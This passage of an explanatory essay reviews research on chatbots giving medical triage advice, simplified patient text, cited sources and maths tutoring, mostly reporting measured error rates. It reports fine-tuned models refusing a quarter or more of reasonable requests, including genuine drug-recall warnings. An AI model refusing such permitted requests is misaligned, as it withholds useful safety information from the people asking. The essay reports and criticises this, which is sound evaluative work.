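In the result that made the news, the chatbot undertriaged 52% of emergencies, sending the patients to a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of to emergency care. That figure is 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 came from four vignettes about either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma case, the chatbot identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing, then played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

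Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery. ChatGPT Health didn't undertriage any of them in 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 responses would lower the undertriage rate from 52% to 17%. The 52% figure is therefore evidence of a serious weakness in two conditions where the urgency depends on how the illness is progressing, not the chance that ChatGPT Health will miss an emergency. The chatbot also recommended too much care in 65% of responses to cases that patients could have managed at home.

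Other people's remarks changed the chatbot's advice in the edge cases. Its recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with a remark and 8 of 240 without one. The published odds ratio is 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6), compared with about 4.5 from the raw counts. The published figure is larger because the analysis uses a separate baseline for each vignette, and the recommendation shifted much more easily in some vignettes than in others.

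The abstract attributes this to friends and relatives who minimised the symptoms, but the remarks also included false alarms. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 with a remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted. The remarks had no significant effect in the clear cases. This is good evidence that an irrelevant remark can change the advice, but weak evidence that it makes the advice dangerous.

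The crisis messages are a clearer example of control that depends on the starting point. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a helpline number to people at risk of suicide. For a 27-year-old who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the same message included normal blood tests. Across 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in four. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for those who did, even though having a method in mind means greater risk.

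### How much the format matters

OpenAI welcomed the research but said the test didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Word & Brown's news report *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*. Digital Health Insights reports that the company says the chatbot is meant for conversations in which users provide more context through follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would probably do worse because they leave out symptoms that the vignettes stated clearly.

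Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the results depended on the format. In the original test, the chatbot had to answer with a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and ask no questions. The researchers first gave each of five general-purpose models an asthma case of their own, 25 times with the forced letter and 25 times with a free answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose emergency care in none of the forced answers and all of the free ones. GPT-5.2 chose it in 4 of the forced answers and all 25 of the free ones. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

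This seemed to support OpenAI's objection, but a second experiment with the original vignettes complicated it. Six models answered all 60 in several formats, including these three:

| Format | Answers in the accepted range, all vignettes | Undertriage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, forced letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's own style, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's own style, forced letter | 84.4% | 21% |

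Here free answers did slightly worse overall and much worse on the emergencies. All the undertriaged free answers recommended same-day care. The scale had no level for that, so the two grading models counted it as 24 to 48 hours. Many free answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if a further check turned out badly. A doctor might do the same on the phone, but would then wait for the result.

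Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the 52% isn't a stable finding across models. That seems right, and it's a good reason not to quote the figure as an error rate. But their results don't show that ChatGPT Health is reliable, because they couldn't test it. OpenAI doesn't offer it in their region. Their second experiment also used only the basic version of each vignette, without the remarks from friends. In a smaller check, they gave two models all 16 symptom-only variants of the asthma vignette and all 16 of the ketoacidosis vignette. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 7 of the asthma variants and 9 of the ketoacidosis variants, and its advice varied particularly when the message included somebody's remark. Neither team let the chatbot ask a question and get an answer, so neither tested OpenAI's claim that follow-up questions would help.

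A hospital can control a chatbot by choosing its answer format. Software can easily act on an answer given as a letter, but requiring a letter can turn one model's good advice into bad advice and leave another model unaffected. The hospital therefore has to test the exact format that parents will see.

### Newer models on respiratory questions

A later test gave lower rates of undertriage. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots in July 2026 and published the results in November. Fifty of the questions described emergencies. ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4 of them (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash undertriaged 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 undertriaged 11 (22%).

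The results don't show that undertriage has fallen from 52% to 8%, because the tests differed in several ways that could each change the rate. The January test used a dedicated health product running on a small version of GPT-5, while the July test used general chatbots. The 64 emergency responses in January were variations on two conditions, but the 50 in July came from separate questions. Xiao and colleagues let the chatbots answer freely and had two respiratory physicians rate the advice without knowing which chatbot had written it. Their scale had five levels, including one for care on the same day, and they accepted more than one level for some questions. With only 50 emergencies, ChatGPT-5.5's true rate on questions like these could also be between about 2% and 19%.

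The undertriage rate may also depend on the illness. A largely overlapping team used similar methods in *Large language models for late-life depression* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). ChatGPT undertriaged 16.7% of 30 high-risk questions, Gemini 26.7% and the Chinese chatbot Doubao 36.7%. ChatGPT's rate was twice its rate for breathing emergencies, but the samples were so small that the difference could be chance.

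Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked every respiratory question twice, in separate conversations with identical wording. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent advice for 94% of the questions, Gemini for 89.3% and Grok for 84.7%. For 2 of ChatGPT's 150 questions and 8 of Grok's, the two answers were at least two levels of urgency apart, or one recommended emergency care and the other routine care or staying at home. The two rounds were about ten days apart, and the companies may have changed their software in between, so random word choice may not explain all of the inconsistency.

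Giving consistent answers is also easiest when the wording is identical. Two parents will describe equally ill children differently, and small differences in wording can lead to opposite advice. A hospital testing how its chatbot handles a child with meningitis should therefore try many descriptions of the same child, including some in which the parent mentions the rash last.

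## Whether the property being controlled is truth and sound reasoning

A hospital that tests a chatbot with many descriptions of the same sick child still has to decide which answers were right. Software can measure an answer's length, tone, format and reading level almost instantly. But checking whether the advice is true takes a clinician or a trustworthy reference, and checking the reasoning means following every step. Developers therefore have a reason to control what they can measure easily.

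### What a reading level leaves out

Many patients need simpler text, and standard formulas can score how simple a text is. Tran, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MedReadCtrl*, fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion weights to rewrite medical text at a requested US school grade. They scored the results with four formulas. One of them, the Automated Readability Index, is

$$\text{ARI}=4.71\,\frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}}+0.5\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-21.43$$

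"Give her one spoonful every six hours" has 31 letters in 7 words and scores 2.9, which is about third grade. "Give her one spoonful every two hours" gets the same score, although a parent who followed it could give twelve doses of paracetamol a day. The other three formulas also score the two instructions the same, because they count only letters, syllables, words and sentences.

The control itself worked moderately well. Over three sets of medical text, the model missed the requested grade by 2.00 grades on average, compared with 2.36 for GPT-4. Without the extra training, the same open model wrote text of nearly the same difficulty whatever grade the team requested. (The paper prints the wrong formula for one of its four measures, the Flesch-Kincaid grade. The printed version gives higher scores to easier text. This is probably a misprint, since using it would have produced much larger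 errors.)

Tran and colleagues checked in two ways whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. They measured how many words each rewrite shared with a reference text. This is a weak test of meaning, since the two dosing instructions above differ in meaning but share six of their seven words. Two clinicians from their own team also rated rewrites of 30 medical texts at four grade levels. On a scale where 5 means fully accurate and 3 means minor inaccuracies, the fine-tuned model averaged 4.61 for accuracy and GPT-4 averaged 4.33.

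They conclude that controlling readability does not compromise the content, but their ratings suggest that it does at the simplest level. Accuracy averaged 4.33 at grade 2, compared with 4.80 at grade 8. If every rating had been either 3 or 5, about a third of the grade 2 texts would have contained an inaccuracy. The patients who most need simple text may therefore get the least accurate version.

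Some of the changes in meaning would matter to a doctor. The model turned a patient's "frequent dry cough" into a cough that "makes her throat feel dry". It also wrote that a man with episodes of chest pain "gets hurt in his chest a lot", which suggests an injury rather than a heart problem.

The clinicians noticed those two errors, but they gave full marks to a rewrite with a serious omission, even though the rating instructions had told them to look for omissions. The original described an X-ray of the spinal cord after an injection of contrast dye. The grade 2 version was "A special picture of the spine that helps doctors see inside." That sentence is true but leaves out the injection, so a patient who read it wouldn't expect a needle in her back.

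Developers can also let clinicians control the content directly. *Towards Conditioning Clinical Text Generation for User Control* (Koraş, Bahnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for writing hospital discharge documents that handles style and content separately. Before each passage, the model generates a heading and a question for the passage to answer, then pauses so the clinician can edit them. A paediatrician could make the document answer "When should the parents bring her back?", but the model would still write the answer. Automated tests compared the finished text with the doctors' original text for factual consistency and word overlap. One wrong number would barely change the word overlap.

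### Retrieval and citations

Retrieval is a more direct attempt to control truth, because it gives the model a text to rely on. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the usual setup, which works like this:

1. The developer splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
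2. When a question arrives, software converts it in the same way and finds the closest passages.
3. The software puts those passages in front of the model along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer and cites the passages as sources.

The search can return the wrong passage. British pharmacies sell children's paracetamol in two strengths, 120 mg and 250 mg per 5 ml, with almost identically worded instructions. If the search returns the passage for the weaker syrup when the parent has the stronger one, the model may correctly copy "5 ml". A 12 kg child, who may have at most 180 mg, would then get 250 mg.

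Even with the right passage, the model can read the wrong row of a dosing table. It can also copy the dose correctly but add advice that isn't in the passage, such as repeating the dose every two hours. Or it can attach a real link to a sentence that the linked page doesn't support. A parent who sees the link may assume somebody has checked the sentence.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three things a reader needs to know about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it applies to the reader's situation. A leaflet on adult doses could exist and support the sentence that cites it, but following it could still be dangerous for a three-year-old.

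In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the sources LLMs cite support their claims. They used SourceCheckup, a method they had explained in an earlier version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2024). GPT-4 wrote a question from a medical web page, and the model under test answered it with a list of sources. GPT-4 then split the answer into separate statements and compared each one with every source on the list. A statement counted as supported if at least one source backed it up, even if the model had cited that source for a different statement.

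In the 2025 version, which covered seven models and 800 questions, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. In the 2024 version, only 40% to 70% of the links produced by models without web search worked, while GPT-4 with web search did not invent links. Web search had largely solved the problem of invented sources, but many claims still went beyond what the sources said.

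The unsupported statements seem to be concentrated in certain answers. A sample of GPT-4's answers in the 2024 version had four or five statements each. If GPT-4o's answers were similar and 30% of statements were unsupported at random, only about a fifth of answers would be fully supported, but about half were. A hospital that could identify the bad answers would have fewer to review than if the unsupported statements were spread at random.

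These figures measure whether the cited source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. A true statement with a careless link counts as unsupported, and a false one copied from a bad web page counts as supported. The models are also old, but *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* tested newer ones, including GPT-5.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.0. In one set of GPT-5.0's answers, only about 62% of citations to journal articles and 36% of citations to books passed full verification. Citation errors continued in newer models, although this test measured something different from SourceCheckup.

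Lawyers have had the same problem with retrieval, even in products advertised as free of hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. All the tools hallucinated often enough to contradict the advertising, though less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval.

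Legal sources also go out of date, and a search by meaning can miss this. A US abortion ruling from before 2022 is a genuine document that closely matches a question about abortion law, but the Supreme Court has since abandoned the legal test it applies. Similarly, a search could return a withdrawn medical guideline because it matches the parent's question better than its replacement does.

### Requests that make no sense

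A parent might ask, "Why is paracetamol safer than Calpol?" Calpol is a British brand of paracetamol, so any answer that explained why one is safer would be false. It might also lead the parent to give both and double the dose.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested five models on requests of this kind. They chose 50 drugs, each with one brand name and one generic name, and asked for a persuasive letter saying that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic instead. In an earlier study, the same models had matched brand and generic names almost perfectly.

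GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote all 50 letters. The smaller of two Llama 3 models wrote 47, and the larger one refused to write 21. A model can therefore do very well on a test of drug names and still write a letter that contradicts its correct answers.

Better prompts helped a lot. When Chen and colleagues told the models that they could refuse, GPT-4o refused 31 times and GPT-4 refused 32 times. When they also told the models to recall how the two names were related, each refused 47 times and correctly explained why. With both instructions, GPT-4o-mini refused 31 times and the larger Llama refused 46 times.

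Counting refusals isn't enough. With both instructions, the smaller Llama refused 33 of the 50 requests without explaining the mistake. A parent who got such a refusal would still not know that her two bottles contained the same drug.

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Llama on 300 examples of good refusals and tested both on cancer drugs that were not in the examples. GPT-4o-mini went from refusing 12 of 100 requests to refusing all 100, and gave the correct reason 79 times. Llama went from 30 refusals to 99, with the correct reason 70 times. The improvement carried over to requests about singers, writers and places, so the models had learned more than a list of drug names.

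The fine-tuned models also refused some reasonable requests. Out of 20, GPT-4o-mini carried out 15 and Llama carried out 12. Chen and colleagues describe this as a successful balance and say the training did not lead to over-rejection. But refusing a quarter or more of reasonable requests seems like a serious drawback, though 20 requests are too few to measure the rate precisely.

Half of those 20 requests concerned real drug recalls. A recall may affect only one manufacturer's version of a drug, for example because of contamination, so "avoid this brand and take the generic" can be good advice. A chatbot that refused such requests because both products have the same active ingredient could block a genuine warning.

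All five models are old and answered without reasoning first. Chen and colleagues expect models that reason first to do better, but a hospital would have to repeat the test on the model it uses, with both senseless and sensible requests.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Kim, Jeong and colleagues, in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, list incomplete chains of reasoning as one of five kinds of medical hallucination. They note that medical errors often use the right technical terms and look logical, so people without expertise struggle to spot them. Pupils have the same difficulty spotting a mathematics tutor's errors.

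A model used as a tutor can reach the right answer by a wrong method. For example, it might explain that $2^2$ is 4 because you multiply the number by the power. The answer is correct, but a pupil who uses the same method on $3^2$ will get 6 instead of 9. Training the model only on whether its final answers are correct rewards this explanation as much as a valid one.

Measuring the quality of reasoning therefore means judging each step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a worked solution, or confirm that there isn't one. Human experts marked the errors beforehand. Among solutions with correct final answers, invalid steps were more common on harder problems, so checking only the answer is most misleading on difficult work. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, was better at finding errors than GPT-4o.

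Models wrote those solutions, and pupils make different mistakes. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a lesson because its tasks include finding and correcting a pupil's mistake and responding as a teacher would. Models that were good at solving problems were not necessarily good at teaching. A school should therefore test a tutor on its own pupils' working, including wrong methods that give right answers and valid but unusual methods.

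### Models as graders

Expert time is expensive, so many of these studies used a language model to do some of the grading. How closely the grader matched human experts depended on what it had to judge:

| Study | What the grader judged | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Whether a model refused a request and explained the flaw | Same verdict on 98% of 50 outputs |
| Wu and colleagues | Whether a web page supports a statement | Same verdict as most of three doctors on 88% of 284 pairs |
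| Tran and colleagues | Which of two simplified medical texts is better | Graders preferred the fine-tuned model's text in 60.0% of cases, and clinicians in 71.7% |

The graders did best when they had to identify something definite in the text, such as a refusal. They did less well at judging what would suit a patient. In one case, clinicians preferred "pain in the area where the legs and hips meet" for a reader at grade 5, but the model grader preferred "groin pain". (The 60.0% and 71.7% are totals, so they don't show how often the two sides agreed on individual texts.)

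Wu and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority verdict more often than the doctors agreed with each other. A majority of three makes fewer mistakes than one doctor, so an accurate grader tends to agree with the majority more often than with any one doctor. If three doctors are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, any two of them agree 82% of the time, and their majority is right 97% of the time. A model that is also right 90% of the time would agree with the majority 88% of the time, which is what GPT-4 achieved. The result is therefore consistent with GPT-4 being only about as good a grader as one doctor, which is still useful.

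The experts' verdicts are uncertain too. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged models' answers in health care. The panels generally had five or fewer members, and the main weaknesses included subjective judgements and a lack of standard criteria.

A grader can also agree with doctors at a high rate and still be useless. If 95% of a chatbot's answers are right, a grader that approves everything will agree with a perfect panel of doctors 95% of the time and catch no errors. A hospital should therefore ask what share of the wrong answers the grader caught.

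A grader will catch a smaller share of a chatbot's errors if it makes the same mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of answers wrong and the grader misses one in ten of those errors. Then 0.5% of all answers are wrong and still pass. But if half of the errors come from a factual error that the grader also makes, it misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so 2.75% of all answers are wrong and still pass.

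Models used as graders also tend to give higher scores to answers from their own model family. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using Anthropic's Claude to grade models from OpenAI and Meta. A grader from another company can still make the same mistake as the chatbot if both were trained on the same misleading web pages.

### Whether checking is easier than writing

Supporters of model graders can reply that checking an answer is often easier than writing one. For example, it's easier to confirm that 14 solves $3(2x-1)=81$ than to find the solution. The evidence for this view is strongest on tasks where the grader has something definite to compare the answer with.

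In the 2024 version of SourceCheckup, GPT-4 both wrote answers with citations and checked whether citations supported the statements. About 30% of the statements it wrote with the help of a web search had no support in its own sources. When it only had to compare one statement with one page, it agreed with the majority view of the doctors 88% of the time.

A developer could use this to check every statement before the patient sees the answer. Out of 1,000 statements, 300 would be unsupported. If the checker was right 88% of the time on both supported and unsupported statements, it would remove 264 of the 300, along with 84 of the 700 supported ones. Of the remaining 652, 36 would be unsupported, which is 5.5% instead of 30%. This is a large improvement, but the 84 supported statements it deleted might include an important warning. The result would also be worse if the checker repeated the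 writer's misreadings. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes correcting claims one at a time, which could save some of the supported statements.

The drug letters also support the reply. The models could match the names when asked directly, but still wrote letters that treated the two names as different drugs. A separate check of whether the two names meant the same drug would probably have stopped most of the letters. But someone has to know which fact to check, and Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can anticipate this for every senseless request.

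Checking an answer is harder when the grader has no reference to compare it with. A long mathematical argument may contain one subtle error, and finding it can take as much skill as solving the problem. Similarly, a grader can't use a formulary to determine whether an explanation suits a frightened parent.

Claim-by-claim checking also misses omissions. If an answer about a child's fever leaves out the warning about a rash, the checker has no statement to compare with a source and may approve every sentence. Physicians can list the points an answer must include, as they did for HealthBench, but they have to think of the rash warning before a parent asks.

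## Whether correct answers lead to correct decisions

Even if the physicians think of the rash and the chatbot's answer includes the warning, the child benefits only if her parent describes the right symptoms, notices the warning among the other advice and acts on it. Likewise, a tutor's explanation is useful only if the pupil can later solve a similar problem alone. Two randomised experiments, one with medical scenarios and one in mathematics lessons, measured how people did after using a chatbot. In both, chatbot users did no better than people without a chatbot, and on some measures they did worse.

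### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of an illness and asked what they would do if they had it. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. The five levels went from looking after yourself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve.

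The team randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers). The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions they had in mind. The team collected 600 responses per group.

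Bean and colleagues also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
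| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that a little under half of the control group succeeded. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a level of care, and all four tended to underestimate how urgent the illness was.

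On their own, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average but chose the right level of care in only 56.3%. A participant who always copied the model's choice of care would therefore have been wrong more than 40% of the time. Some of these errors were too cautious rather than dangerous, since only an exact match counted as right. So the trial's result on conditions shows that the models' good knowledge did not reach participants, while its result on care partly reflects mediocre advice from the models themselves.

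### Where the right answer got lost

Some of the loss happened because participants didn't tell the chatbot enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed. Only seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Several participants mainly asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited the answers the model could give.

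The models made mistakes too. In two conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model gave a British user part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

A larger loss came from participants leaving out relevant conditions that the model had named. GPT-4o named at least one in 65.7% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. Therefore, at least 47% of participants who were shown a relevant condition left it out.

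The way the models presented their suggestions made this likely. They suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed afterwards, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. The count of suggestions includes every condition the model mentioned, perhaps even some it described as unlikely, so participants could see the correct condition without getting a clear recommendation. They also had little information to help them choose. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

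In the most worrying example, two people had the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is a life-threatening bleed on the brain. According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters story about the trial, one described a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly told that user to go to hospital. The other gave the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot advised lying down in a darkened room. The difference in wording was medically relevant, but a doctor who heard "terrible" would have asked whether the headache was the worst of the patient's life, as doctors are taught to do.

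### What a guarantee would have changed

A guarantee that every sentence was true would have ruled out the wrong phone numbers. It might not have helped the second headache patient, because resting in a dark room is reasonable advice for a migraine and the whole reply could have been true.

A stronger guarantee might have ensured that the chatbot named a relevant condition in every conversation. The three models did so in about 69% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of participants then listed one, so no more than about half of the correct suggestions ended up in participants' answers. If that proportion had stayed the same, a chatbot that always named a relevant condition would have raised its users' success rate to about 50% at most, which is roughly the rate the control group achieved with search engines and websites.

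Making the software always give the same answer to the same message would not have solved the headache problem either, because the two messages were different. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a general-purpose model on Japanese descriptions of symptoms. Nearly eliminating randomness made the model's answers more reproducible, but it still gave advice that was not urgent enough when there were danger signs.

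A fixed list of questions would probably have helped more. If software had asked both people whether the headache was sudden and whether their neck was stiff, and had shown the emergency message after any "yes", both would have seen the same advice. That still wouldn't have guaranteed that they followed it. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, found that research on whether people follow chatbots' advice mostly relies on what they say they intend to do, rather than on observing what they do. In the experiments it covers, people were less willing to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's.

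### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers usually test medical models with exam questions, such as those in MedQA. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios, and the models mostly passed. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than its users' success rate at naming conditions. It was also higher than their success rate at choosing care in 26 of the 30. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam while its users scored below 20%.

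An exam question includes the findings that matter, in medical language, and a short list of possible answers, whereas a worried person has to work most of this out alone. The scenarios deliberately included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to decide which facts to pass on.

The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with how well people did, so a developer couldn't have used them to predict which scenarios would go badly. This part of the evidence is weaker, because some scenarios had very few matching questions (10 for subarachnoid haemorrhage and 6 for tinnitus), and scores based on so few questions would correlate poorly with almost any measure.

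Simulated patients seem more realistic because they hold a conversation. The team had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 chats and told it to use everyday language, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms. It named a relevant condition in 60.7% of chats and chose the right care in 57.3%, much better than the people had done.

The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one, whereas real participants given the same combination disagreed with each other. When simulated patients' success at choosing care was 10 percentage points higher in one scenario than in another, real participants' success was only 2 to 3 points higher. Simulated patients' success at naming conditions was unrelated to real participants' success. One likely reason is that a single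 model played every patient. That model also had medical knowledge that an instruction to act like a layperson can't remove.

A developer can make simulated patients less forthcoming. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* describes training conversations in which the simulated user's first message gives a minimal, partial or full account of the problem. Any remaining details stay in a private record, and at randomly chosen points the model gets an instruction to ask for what is missing. The developers based the proportions of minimal, partial and full accounts on a study of 10,965 real conversations between people and chatbots. This method imitates the incomplete first messages in the Oxford trial, but not the participants who read a correct suggestion and ignored it.

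### Newer models and follow-up questions

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and OpenAI has since retired the model that most of the public would have used. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that a company spokesperson said current models are significantly better at health questions and cited internal data showing fewer errors in potentially urgent situations. Better models could raise the 56.3% success rate in choosing care, and OpenAI's own comparison with physicians suggests they may also ask for missing details more often. But a test of written answers can't show whether people act on them, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether gains on such tests will carry over to real users.

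The participants weren't ill, either. Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford network that evaluates medical AI, told CNA that people may ask about made-up scenarios differently from their own health. This could bias the results in either direction. Real patients might do better because they can say how a headache feels when the chatbot asks, and they have more reason to make an effort than someone paid £2.25. Real users might also do worse, since the participants left out symptoms even with a written list, which a frightened parent wouldn't have. The control group worked under the same artificial conditions, so the comparison between the groups is more trustworthy than the success rates.

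The trial therefore needs repeating with current models. The Oxford team plans a similar study in other countries and languages, according to Newsmax. Syfrah, a website that copies trial registrations, lists a randomised trial in which laypeople use either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine to diagnose common diseases and decide on care. This trial is the closest match to the Oxford design, but its registration contains no results.

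There is even less evidence from ordinary clinics. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) searched up to November 2025 for studies that followed real patients using triage software in primary care. Four studies qualified, and all of them tested older software that follows fixed rules, not language models.

None of the four studies measured whether patients came to harm. In a Finnish study of 877 patients, the software's advice was rated "safe" in 97.6% of cases, although it matched the nurse's in only 53.7% and was less urgent than hers in 17.2%. The researchers counted most of the less urgent advice as safe because they judged it harmless.

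Other teams have addressed the incomplete descriptions directly by building chatbots that ask questions before they answer. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Webster, Virmani and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Google called Wayfinding AI. The team tested its designs in four studies with 163 people in all, who asked about their own health. In a randomised comparison, participants rated Wayfinding AI as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their concerns than an ordinary chatbot. They valued the questions even when the answer came several turns later. These are ratings, so we can't tell whether anyone made a better decision.

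Google's AMIE has also interviewed real patients. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had 100 adults chat with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. This is encouraging evidence that a model can get the information needed for a diagnosis from people who are actually ill. But the study had no comparison group, and each patient went on to see a clinician. The patients had also already decided to seek care, the decision most of the Oxford participants got wrong.

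Asking questions helps only if the model uses the answers. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models doing triage step by step relied too heavily on the patient's opening complaint. If the parent begins by mentioning paracetamol, a model with this weakness might ask about rashes, get a "yes" and still treat the conversation as one about doses.

Some of the newest designs have had only limited testing. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) describes a triage tool that asks follow-up questions. In one version, GPT-5.2 runs the tool, simulates the patient and grades alongside human raters. Given the Oxford results, success with a simulated patient justifies testing the tool with people but can't replace that testing.

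### Practice with a chatbot, exams without one

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran the mathematics experiment at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023 and reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in PNAS in 2025). Nearly a thousand pupils took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops.

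Only the practice differed between the groups, which the team assigned by class. Some pupils had their books and notes. Others had a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, with instructions to help them solve the problem. The rest had GPT-4 with a longer prompt that contained the correct solution and common mistakes, written by teachers, and told the model to give hints without revealing the full answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the effects from which these average scores follow:

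| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Chatbot restricted to hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The restricted one raised practice scores by 127% and made no measurable difference to exam scores. Pupils with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the restricted one overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

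Wrong answers are an obvious possible cause. When the team asked the plain chatbot "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. It made logical errors in 42% of its answers and arithmetic errors in 8%.

Bastani and colleagues think copying answers harmed pupils more than learning wrong methods from the chatbot did. If pupils had learned wrong methods, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones the chatbot got wrong, but its logical errors had no significant effect on exam scores. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its logical errors did, although pupils of this age should find arithmetic errors easier to spot, which suggests they weren't reading the working. Pupils most often asked the plain chatbot for the answer, whereas those with the restricted one increasingly asked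 for help or tried their own solutions.

The same analysis gives a rough idea of what a guarantee of correct answers would have done. On problems where the plain chatbot never made a mistake, it raised practice scores by an estimated 36 percentage points. The estimated effect on the exam was still a loss of 3.5 points (95% interval from a loss of about 9 to a gain of about 2), compared with a loss of 5.4 over all problems. So perfect answers would have made practice look much more successful without clearly preventing the harm. Copying is the better-supported explanation for the harm, but there was a weak sign that arithmetic errors carried over to the exam, and the data don't rule out some contribution from them.

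The longer prompt prevented most of the harm. It gave the chatbot the correct solution and also told it not to give the pupil the answer, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. If copying was the main problem, withholding the answer mattered more. Control was useful here, but it had to limit how much of the work the chatbot did for the pupil.

### Later evidence on learning

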